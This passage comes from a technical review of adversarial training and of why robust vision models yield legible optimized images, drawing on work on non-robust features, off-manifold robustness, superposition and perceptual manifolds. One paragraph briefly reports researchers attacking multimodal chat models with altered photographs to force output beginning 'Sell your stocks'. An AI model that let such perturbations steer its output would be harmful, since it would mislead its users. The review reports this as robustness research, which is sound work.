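The inner loop solves the maximization. It holds the weights fixed, changes the image along the gradient to raise the error, and pulls the change back whenever it exceeds the limit $\epsilon$. The outer loop then holds the change fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the error on the altered image. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

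The inner loop of adversarial training optimizes inputs much like the methods that produce explanations. Adversarial training therefore repeatedly trains the network on inputs optimized against it, paired with the correct labels. Each step of the inner loop takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so with ten steps per attack, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

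The limit can apply to each pixel or to the length of the whole change. A per-pixel limit of 4/255 means no pixel value may differ from the original by more than 4 of its 255 brightness steps.

### Clear pictures without an image prior

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the error with respect to each pixel. The plots looked like noise for standard networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the objects for adversarially trained ones. The researchers did not process the gradients beyond rescaling the values and clipping the extremes.

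Tsipras and colleagues then followed the gradients much further than the inner loop does. On a simplified version of ImageNet, they trained a network to withstand changes of length 1 and attacked it with changes of length 40. The altered photographs often looked like another class, while the same attack on a standard network produced noisy versions of the originals. Researchers now say that such a network has *perceptually aligned gradients*, meaning that following its input gradient toward a class adds features that people recognize as that class. The evidence was a set of example pictures, and Tsipras and colleagues described their experiments as "only exploratory".

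Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same property to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They fitted a normal distribution to the photographs of a class, drew a blurry random image from it, and followed the gradient of a robust ResNet-50 toward that class. The optimizer had no image prior, but the starting image already had some of the class's typical colours and layout.

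Santurkar and colleagues tested the robust classifier's pictures with two automated measures. The Inception Score is high when another classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN on this measure (36.0 against 7.4). They explain the contradiction by noting that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. The high Inception Score is therefore poor evidence that people would recognize the pictures.

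The classifier behind these images was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so recognizable pictures evidently don't require high benchmark accuracy. They also don't require a classifier that has learned the right features. When Santurkar and colleagues trained some robust classifiers to tell horses from zebras, following the gradient changed the background instead of the animal, which is what a method meant to expose shortcuts should do.

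*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) studied the layer just before the final classification. The researchers adjusted one photograph until its activations in that layer matched those of a second photograph. With a standard ResNet-50, the adjusted picture often still looked like the first photograph, even though the activations matched closely. With a robust ResNet-50, it came to resemble the second.

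They also measured how far the starting photograph had to change before the network's activations came close to the target. A small change was enough for the standard network, but the robust network needed one much larger than the $\epsilon$ used in training. Adversarial training had therefore changed the network well beyond the small neighbourhoods that the inner loop searches. This distance can be measured without human judgement, but a large change to the image isn't necessarily a meaningful one.

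Feature visualization also worked on the robust network without any penalty or random shifts. Each unit gave the same kind of pattern from many starting images, and similar patterns appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Engstrom and colleagues see this as a way to avoid the problem of image priors. Adversarial training builds the prior into the network instead of the optimizer. The prior then also affects the network's decisions, so the picture reflects the network's own behavior.

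Most of this early evidence consisted of pictures. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (Rojas-Gomez, Yeh et al., 2021) added a more practical test by training a simple generator to turn activations back into images. The generator worked better with a robust encoder than with a standard one. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) still treated the idea that robust networks are easier to understand as an unconfirmed hypothesis. The later experiments that tested people on feature visualizations and metamers supported it, within limits.

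### How much robustness it takes

If legible gradients came only from adversarial training, they might be a quirk of that procedure. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tried *randomized smoothing*, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

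A larger noise level $\sigma$ makes the classifier more robust but less accurate. Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy photographs and approximated the smoothed classifier's gradient with 20 noisy copies per step. They followed this gradient toward a class and judged the resulting images by eye. The objects were recognizable, but many images lacked overall coherence. One image of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. A large $\sigma$ tended to produce a single object, while a small $\sigma$ scattered features of the class across the image.

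The gradient of a smoothed network is the average of the original network's gradients over noisy copies. Several optimizers for feature visualization also average over altered copies, so one could describe part of this result as a change of optimizer. The amount of noise also matters. Feather and colleagues found that training on random perturbations as large as adversarial ones didn't make metamers much clearer. That finding is compatible with this one because, with $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise on an image of 224 by 224 pixels has a typical length of about 194, compared with the limit of 1 that Tsipras and colleagues used for their simplified ImageNet.

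Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, tested how little adversarial training is enough. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different limits on how much each pixel could change.

| Limit during training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
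| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The gradients reportedly looked meaningful at every limit, including 1/255, where accuracy did not fall and a stronger attack still succeeded almost every time. *MAGIC* (2022) builds on the same idea, using a "quasi-robust" classifier that stays accurate enough to classify images as well as generate them.

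Aggarwal and colleagues measured alignment only indirectly, by using heatmaps to locate birds in photographs and counting how often the resulting box overlapped sufficiently with the true one. The share rose from 60.4% for a standard ResNet-50 to 77.9% with their smallest limit, then fell to 69.9% when the limit was four times larger. Classification accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.7% and then to 70.0%. The result suggests that more robustness doesn't always bring more alignment, although locating a bird is not the same as producing a legible picture of one.

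Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks to have aligned gradients, without showing them any attacked images, and then measured robustness. Their loss adds a penalty to the ordinary classification error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_c,\; g(x,c)\big)\Big],$$

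where $g(x,c)$ is the direction in which the image should change to look more like class $c$. Nobody knows the correct direction, so they tried several substitutes. The simplest points from the photograph to the average image of the class. A more elaborate one comes from a diffusion model. It compares the model's denoising direction when the model knows the class with its direction when it doesn't, and the difference shows what the class adds. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

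| Training | No attack | Changes of length 0.5 | Changes of 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients toward the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, limit on length | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

Aligning the gradients gave networks much of the robustness of adversarial training, but they lost more accuracy. For a vision transformer, however, the diffusion-based method was more accurate than adversarial training both without attack (85.8% against 72.8%) and with changes of length 0.5 (61.0% against 43.0%). All these experiments used small datasets. Ganz and colleagues also found that raising $\lambda$ made networks more robust and their gradients more aligned. They measured robustness but judged alignment by looking at altered images because, they write, no quantitative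 measure of it existed.

An average of thousands of cats is a blur, and subtracting a photograph of a dog from it doesn't give anything that a person would draw to turn the dog into a cat. But as in photographs, coarse patterns dominate over fine ones in the difference. Training on this target gave 47% accuracy under attack, as one would expect if losing sensitivity to fine patterns accounted for much of the robustness, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

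### Robust versions of CLIP and DINO

Foundation models are costly to train, so researchers usually make them robust by fine-tuning an existing one. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, did this for CLIP and DINO, an image-only model, with two passes through ImageNet and a limit of 4/255. One of their two methods, TeCoA, trains CLIP to match attacked images with the right class names. The other, FARE, needs no labels and minimizes

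$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\lVert \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta) \big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one. FARE therefore teaches the new encoder to represent an attacked image the way the original represented the clean one.

Croce and colleagues then optimized images starting from an almost uniform grey, with a limit on the total change as the only image prior. In *feature inversion*, the image has to match the encoder's representation of a photograph, which is only 640 numbers. Standard CLIP produced noise, while the images made with robust CLIP showed the photograph's subjects, colours and layout, and some small details such as text. In *text inversion*, the image has to match a caption. Standard CLIP produced mostly noise, while robust CLIP produced recognizable features of famous paintings and public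 figures, which shows that CLIP had stored information about them. These images looked less realistic than those from feature inversion.

The descriptions are based on example pictures, but Croce and colleagues also reconstructed 100 photographs with each encoder and used every encoder to rate how similar the reconstructions were to the originals. The table shows the ratings from the two standard encoders.

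| Encoder used to rebuild the photographs | Similarity according to standard CLIP | Similarity according to standard DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Standard DINO | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Robust DINO (FARE) | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The noise images optimized on standard CLIP are nearly identical to the photographs by CLIP's similarity score, but have almost no similarity to them under DINO. Images optimized on robust CLIP are much more similar to the photographs under DINO. This tests whether the similarity transfers to another encoder, not whether people can interpret the images. The two encoders' scores may also be on different scales, so only comparisons within a column are safe.

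Fine-tuning also brought the encoders closer to human judgement. On a dataset in which people chose which of two images looked more like a third, a convolutional CLIP matched their choices 87.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 90.6% after FARE and 92.3% after TeCoA. DINO's agreement rose only from 90.2% to 90.9%. A larger CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, did worse than the smaller ones before and after robust training, but it was trained on a different image dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

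Even without robust training, CLIP gave interpretable pictures when Croce and colleagues optimized 32 altered copies of the image together, much as Fort and Whitaker had found with their layered images. Pictures from the robust versions of CLIP still looked better and had less high-frequency noise. Using both methods on the same models shows that the optimizer and the training each contribute, although nobody has measured how much each contributes here.

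### The cost at web scale

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP from the start, using a billion-image web dataset, instead of adding it at the end. The table compares the resulting model, ΔCLIP, with a standard CLIP and two versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for robustness. The figures for performance under attack come from a random sample of 1,000 test images. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

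| Model | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet at 4/255 | ImageNet-A, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP, 336-pixel images | 76.6% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% |
| CLIP fine-tuned with FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% |

Fine-tuning greatly reduces the range of tasks the model can handle, though it lowers ordinary ImageNet accuracy only a little. The fine-tuned versions started from a 224-pixel CLIP that scored 70.8% on ImageNet-A. FARE lowered that score by 47 points, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself by less than 5. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes the models overfit to it. ΔCLIP avoids much of this loss, but on satellite photographs it reached only 37.8%, compared with about 61% for the standard CLIP.

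The table doesn't show how much accuracy ΔCLIP loses for its robustness, because it includes no standard model of the same size trained on the same data. ΔCLIP is larger than the other models and learned from different images and captions. A comparable standard model might well have scored above 74.8%.

Adversarial training usually takes five to ten times more computation than ordinary training, according to Wang and colleagues. They reduced this by training the model on most of its 5.76 billion samples as 112-by-112-pixel images, with only two attack steps each, before moving to larger images and more steps. Training still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors.

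Croce and colleagues report only one observation about legibility. They attacked chat models that use these encoders, trying to make them output a sentence beginning "Sell your stocks". When the chat model had also gone through adversarial training, and the limit was as high as 16/255, the altered photographs seemed to contain parts of the sentence as visible letters. People can read these changes, which correctly suggest that written words influence the model. But a few examples can't show whether larger robust models give clearer pictures than smaller ones, and the inversions were made with encoders of roughly one size.

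### Did the standard model need the fine patterns?

A theoretical example from Tsipras and colleagues gives a reason to worry about what adversarial training removes. The label $y$ is either +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly toward the label. If there are 10,000 weak features with mean $0.04y$, each one alone predicts the label correctly only 51.6% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it predicts the label correctly more than 99.99% of the time.

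An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.08 moves that average from 0.04 to −0.04, and a classifier that relies on it is then almost always wrong. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this setting, adversarial training makes a linear classifier rely on the strong feature alone, which gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack. They also prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on clean data can be right at most 19% of the time under this attack. More training data doesn't help, because this trade-off comes from the data's distribution.

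Now suppose that people can see only the strong feature. The most accurate classifier for clean data gives it a weight of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ and gives each weak feature a weight of $2 \times 0.04 = 0.08$. In this classifier's best input of a given length, the visible feature makes up

$$\frac{2.94^2}{2.94^2 + 10{,}000 \times 0.08^2} \approx 12\%$$

of the squared length. After adversarial training it makes up 100%. The picture has become perfectly clear, but it hides what made the original classifier accurate. On a typical input, the weak features contribute about 32 to the original classifier's score and the strong one about 2.9.

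In the earlier linear example, the fine patterns mostly cancelled out in photographs, so a clean picture was more faithful. Here their effects all go in the same direction, which makes the noisy picture more faithful. Adversarial training can therefore remove either clutter or evidence, depending on whether the fine patterns cancel out in real images.

Some of the features that adversarial training discards seem to be real evidence about the label. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s and found that standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly linked to the label, while adversarial training did not. Using only the more strongly linked pixels made a classifier robust under standard training, and adding the weaker ones raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. They also found that adversarial training can improve accuracy when there are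 few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but tends to reduce it as the training set grows. A model trained on more data may therefore lose more accuracy from adversarial training.

Aggarwal and colleagues' network with a limit of 1/255 lost no accuracy, which shows that it didn't need the fine patterns. The standard version could still have been using them, because a network can switch from fine patterns to visible ones that carry the same information.

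This possibility is compatible with either account of why the pictures become clear. One account is that robustness itself makes them legible. Comparisons between standard and robust versions of the same architecture support this, but how robust a network is poorly predicts how legible its pictures are. Gradients looked meaningful in networks that a moderately strong attack could defeat, and in Feather and colleagues' experiments, more robust networks didn't reliably have more recognizable metamers.

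A common cause fits these results better. Adversarial training, heavy smoothing, gradient penalties and blurring inside the network can all make a network less sensitive to fine patterns, which would make it harder to attack and its optimized inputs easier to read. Kaur and colleagues called the root cause unclear. Another possibility is that robust training keeps gradients close to the region of realistic images. In either case, the optimized inputs become clearer because these methods change what the network responds to.

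Someone who wants to explain a standard model therefore can't simply explain its robust version. FARE narrows the gap by tying the new encoder to the original one's representations. Standard DINO also rated photographs rebuilt with robust DINO as similar to the originals (0.82), so it evidently responds to the visible content as well. But this doesn't show how much it relies on that content in photographs, where fine patterns are also present. A direct test would take ordinary photographs, remove the features that the robust model's pictures show, and check whether the standard model's answers change as predicted. Without such a test, the safest option is to deploy the robust model itself and accept its lower accuracy.

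## Geometric and statistical explanations

The clean picture from an adversarially trained network leaves out the fine patterns in the noisy picture, which may be clutter or evidence. There are four different accounts of what these patterns are, each with its own implications for more capable models.

### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of the noise is real evidence. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and *robustly useful* if this holds even after the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

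$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second.

To find out whether such features help with ordinary images, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each training image and changed the image slightly so that a standard network chose that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class, so what looked to people like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels.

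| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because its 43.7% must come mostly from the faint changes. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will mislabel the dogs in the test set as cats.

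In another experiment, they made training images by matching activations in a standard network, as Engstrom and colleagues did. Most of these images still looked like the unrelated photographs they started from, but each was given the label of the image whose activations it matched. Networks trained on them did well on ordinary test images, even networks with a different architecture from the one used to make the images. These images are similar to model metamers, which other networks usually can't recognize. Both findings can be true because training on such images can teach a network patterns it would not otherwise have learned.

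Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a simpler source for some of the accuracy: the faint changes also contain weak traces of robust features. These traces explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a version with random targets. This explanation works less well for fixed targets, where the much stronger visible features point to the wrong class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that neither fool other networks nor teach them anything useful, so not all the noise has to be predictive. But Nakkiran had to design these examples not to transfer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that even the initial sceptics replicated and extended the original findings. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that networks entangle robust and non-robust features,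 which would make it hard to filter out one kind and keep the other.

Even when the noise in an optimized input is predictive, it can give a distorted impression of the model. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose images follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so if the directions are independent, each one's weight is its mean divided by its variance. Suppose a visible direction has mean 1 and variance 1, and a fine one has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Their weights are 1 and 10. On a typical image, each contributes 1 to the score, so they are equally good evidence. But the fine direction makes up 100/101, or 99%, of the optimized input's squared length, because it varies so little between images that it gets a much larger weight.

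In this setting, adversarial training acts as if the variances were larger, which has the most effect where they were small. If it added 1 to both variances, the weights would become 0.5 and about 0.1, and the visible direction would make up 96% of the picture.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as models rely on non-robust features. They add that image priors hide some of what a model uses. In the example, a picture of the visible direction alone would leave out half the evidence. The noisy picture would also be misleading, because it makes the other half look like nearly all of the evidence.

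On this account, the amount and variety of training data should matter most. A pattern whose correlation with the label is $\rho$ stands out from chance after roughly $1/\rho^2$ examples. Going from one million images to 400 million would therefore let a network detect patterns about 20 times weaker, which could make its optimized inputs noisier. Broader data could also make them less noisy, because a pattern that predicts labels in only one collection, such as a compression artifact, becomes less useful when images come from many sources. More parameters would add noise only if a smaller network lacked the capacity to use weak patterns.

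### Changes that lead away from natural images

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) treats natural images as points on a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. A small change to a photograph has one part that moves along this surface and another that moves away from it.

Let $f$ be the model's score for a class and $u$ a little random noise. Because $f(x+u)-f(x)$ is approximately $\nabla f \cdot u$, the average squared effect of the noise is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The same holds for the part of the noise that leads off the surface, so

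$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\text{off}} f\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f\rVert^2}.$$

A model that hardly responds to changes that move an image off the surface therefore has a gradient that points along the surface, towards other natural images. Srinivas and colleagues call this *off-manifold robustness*. It doesn't arise by chance, because if the surface has 20 dimensions in a space of 3,072, a gradient in a random direction has 99.3% of its squared length off the surface.

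They argue that an ideal classifier would have this property. The *Bayes-optimal classifier* knows exactly how likely each image is within each class. If all classes are equally common, its probability for class $i$ is

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid i)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)}.$$

The gradient of this fraction combines the gradients of the likelihoods $p(x \mid i)$, which point along the surface. Anything independent of the class, such as a background equally common for cats and dogs, cancels out, leaving only the parts that distinguish the classes. The likelihoods are zero or undefined away from the surface, so the argument uses a slightly noisy version of the data that covers all of image space.

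Ordinary networks lack this information, but robust training can have a similar effect. It discourages sensitivity to all changes equally. A network can lose its sensitivity to off-surface changes and still tell the classes apart, but it needs some sensitivity to changes along the surface. Robust training should therefore remove the meaningless part of the gradient first. Too much of it should start to remove the meaningful part too, and lower accuracy.

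Srinivas and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, random noise or adversarial attacks. They used an automated measure of visual similarity to compare each network's gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more realistic. As the robustness training got stronger, the similarity rose, peaked and then fell. Accuracy dropped steeply once the networks lost their sensitivity along the surface. Adversarial training on small ImageNet images gave the same rise and fall. This may explain why Aggarwal and colleagues' heatmaps located birds best when the attacks were kept small.

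But a gradient that points along the surface can still be illegible. If faint patterns predict labels in photographs, as in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, the Bayes-optimal classifier uses them too. In the example with two normal distributions, the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient is 99% fine pattern. Srinivas and colleagues could have missed such patterns because they estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. If the autoencoder discards faint patterns, they count as off the surface even when they occur in photographs.

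On this account, higher benchmark accuracy gives little reason to expect cleaner gradients. Benchmarks consist of natural images, so a network can score perfectly however it behaves on other inputs. Broader training data would cover more kinds of image, but even if the surface they lie on grew from 20 dimensions to 200, training would leave the other 2,872 of the 3,072 input dimensions unconstrained. Greater capability should therefore have little effect on the gradients unless the training method also discourages sensitivity to unnatural changes.

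### Features that share directions

In *superposition*, a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, then reading the layer's activations $h$ along direction $v_j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

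The sum is interference from the other features. A photograph contains few of them, so the interference stays small, but an optimizer can adjust thousands of features slightly, each in whichever direction raises the total. The resulting image could look like noise because those features have nothing in common except overlapping directions. As in the earlier linear example, many weak effects add up, but here they needn't predict anything because they are side effects of packing many features into limited space.

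Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea in small networks that had to choose the class with the most evidence in the input. The networks passed the evidence for the classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Stevinson and colleagues predicted the most effective attack from the overlaps between the class directions. Gradient ascent found nearly the same attacks, with cosine similarities from 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

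They then trained vision transformers on real photographs, with a narrow layer before the final classification. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted well how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. But as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adversarial robustness stayed low at every width. Interference between classes in the final layer therefore can't be the main reason the wider networks were vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

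Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained a toy model from Elhage and colleagues (2022) to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. As they made the features rarer in the data, the model packed in more features per dimension and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced both. They could not change or directly measure superposition in real networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, attacked images also activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as ordinary images.

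Critics of the 2022 toy-model results had raised three objections that also bear on these experiments:

- A network with more features gives an attacker more to exploit, even if overlap is not what makes it vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues' result with a wider layer partly answers this, because the attacks stopped although the network still had to represent every class.
- "Features per dimension" depends on the squared size of the weights. In many ordinary networks, rescaling the weights changes this number without changing any classification. The toy model uses the same weights to store and recover features, which avoids the problem but also means that the measure doesn't carry over to other networks.
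- Other researchers found deep, narrow networks to be more robust than shallow, wide ones of similar size. If narrow layers forced more features to overlap, we would expect the reverse. A defender can reply that a deep network may spread its features over more layers.

The evidence from real networks is also inconsistent. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bereska and colleagues in which the estimated number of features could rise as networks became more robust. Shi and colleagues conclude that it is unresolved how important superposition is in ordinary deep networks.

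If superposition does cause the noise, its effect depends on how quickly the number of features grows compared with the width of the network. Suppose an optimizer can adjust each feature separately, and $d$ other features have random directions in $m$ dimensions. Their squared overlap with the target averages $1/m$, so the target's share of the best input's squared length is about

$$\frac{1}{1+d/m}.$$

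With 10,000 other features in 1,000 dimensions, the share is 9%. Making the network four times wider with the same features would raise the share to 29%. The share would stay at 9% if the number of features also quadrupled, and would fall to 4% if that number grew tenfold. Adding parameters could therefore make the picture clearer if they widen the layers, while training on broader data could make it noisier by adding features.

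### How much of image space belongs to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, not just the strongest one. They call this set the class's *perceptual manifold*:

$$\text{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of pixel values, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the network's probability for class $c$. Salvatore and colleagues sampled the set by starting from uniform random noise and following the gradient towards the class until the probability passed 0.9. They used no image prior.

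They then measured how many directions the samples vary in, using the *participation ratio*,

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where each $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one principal direction. If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 50. Directions with little variance hardly count, so one direction with variance 100 and 100 directions with variance 1 give a participation ratio of only about 4.

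| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio of confident inputs | Participation ratio of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, searching for a small image of a cat | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave a dimension of about 20 for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the standard classifier's inputs. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch with people exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

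CLIP has no fixed classes, so the experiment required a similarity of at least 0.6 between the image and a caption. Real photographs typically reach about 0.3 with a simple caption, and white noise about 0.25. All the samples looked like noise. A caption of random letters gave nearly the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

### Why a larger set is closer

Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to adversarial examples with a toy model in which a class is a flat, $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in image space. Take a random image and the random centre of the ellipsoid. In each direction, their expected squared difference is 1/6. A point on the ellipsoid can match the image in $d$ directions if the ellipsoid is large enough, but not in the remaining $D-d$. The expected squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid therefore has the leading term

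$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

For CIFAR-10 images, this squared distance is 509 if $d=20$ and 2 if $d=3{,}060$, compared with 512 between two random images. An attacker allowed to change every pixel value by 8/255 can cover a squared distance of about 3, so a class with 3,060 dimensions might be within reach from almost anywhere. The full formula has a second term, because a real ellipsoid may be too small to match the image even in its own $d$ directions. In a simulation with realistic sizes, the distance fell only to about 50. The toy model therefore explains why a larger dimension brings a class closer, but not how close it gets.

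A test of this idea covered 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and the search had to move further from noise to reach them. A smaller test on ImageNet showed the same trends. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 for natural images.

At 250 dimensions, the leading term is still 470, which would put every class far beyond an attacker's reach. Yet one of the most robust networks was only 71% accurate under attack. An attack starts from a photograph rather than a random point, and it only has to change the answer, not produce 90% confidence in a chosen class. The average distance to a class is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attack can change the answer for a photograph that already lies near a boundary.

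### When the samples become recognizable

Judging by eye, Salvatore and colleagues found the samples recognizable only for the lowest-dimensional classes in the most robust networks. In the network with 71% accuracy under attack, these classes were horse, dog and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 60% accuracy, the recognizable classes were dog and horse, with ratios of about 300. A network with 43% accuracy produced no recognizable samples, and its classes ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions.

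These results suggest that even considerable robustness brings no visible improvement until the dimension has fallen far enough to cross a threshold. They apply to searches that start from pure noise and use no image prior. Other robust networks have produced clear pictures when the search started from a photograph or a blurry average of a class.

The starting point also affects the measured dimension. A perceptual manifold always has as many dimensions as the input space, because a network that gives an image a probability above 0.9 will still do so after a small enough change in any direction. People likewise still see a cat after a faint change to any pixel. The participation ratio instead describes how the samples are spread out, and a search that barely moves from its starting noise will produce samples spread out like that noise. A million images of pure noise would give a participation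 ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the result for the standard classifier. If the search had started from photographs of dogs, it would probably have found confident "cats" that look like dogs and vary in about as few directions as the photographs do.

The figure of 3,060 therefore mainly shows that almost every noise image is close to one the network confidently labels "cat". This makes the link between dimension and robustness less surprising, because a network that changes its answer after tiny changes to noise is likely to do the same with photographs.

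### What the CLIP result says about capability

This account doesn't specify what determines the dimension of a class, so predicting the effect of scale from it requires further assumptions. CLIP's samples still looked like noise, so broad training evidently does not remove the problem.

The result doesn't show that broad training makes it worse either. CLIP had a lower participation ratio than the standard classifier on small images (2,650 against about 3,060), but the two experiments used different definitions of confidence. CLIP and ResNet-50 can't be ranked on full-size images, because a million samples were too few for a stable estimate and both figures are only lower bounds. CLIP's set also contains the recognizable scenes that Fort and Whitaker found with layered images, even if they make up only a tiny fraction of it.

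The 18 networks don't settle the question, because Salvatore and colleagues chose them for their range of robustness and did not vary parameter count or training data separately. The participation ratio is also so close to its maximum in standard networks that it could hardly rise further if explanations became less human-meaningful. The distance from noise to the nearest confident input would be more sensitive for comparing standard models of different sizes, since it can keep shrinking after the participation ratio stops rising.

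## Optimized text for language models

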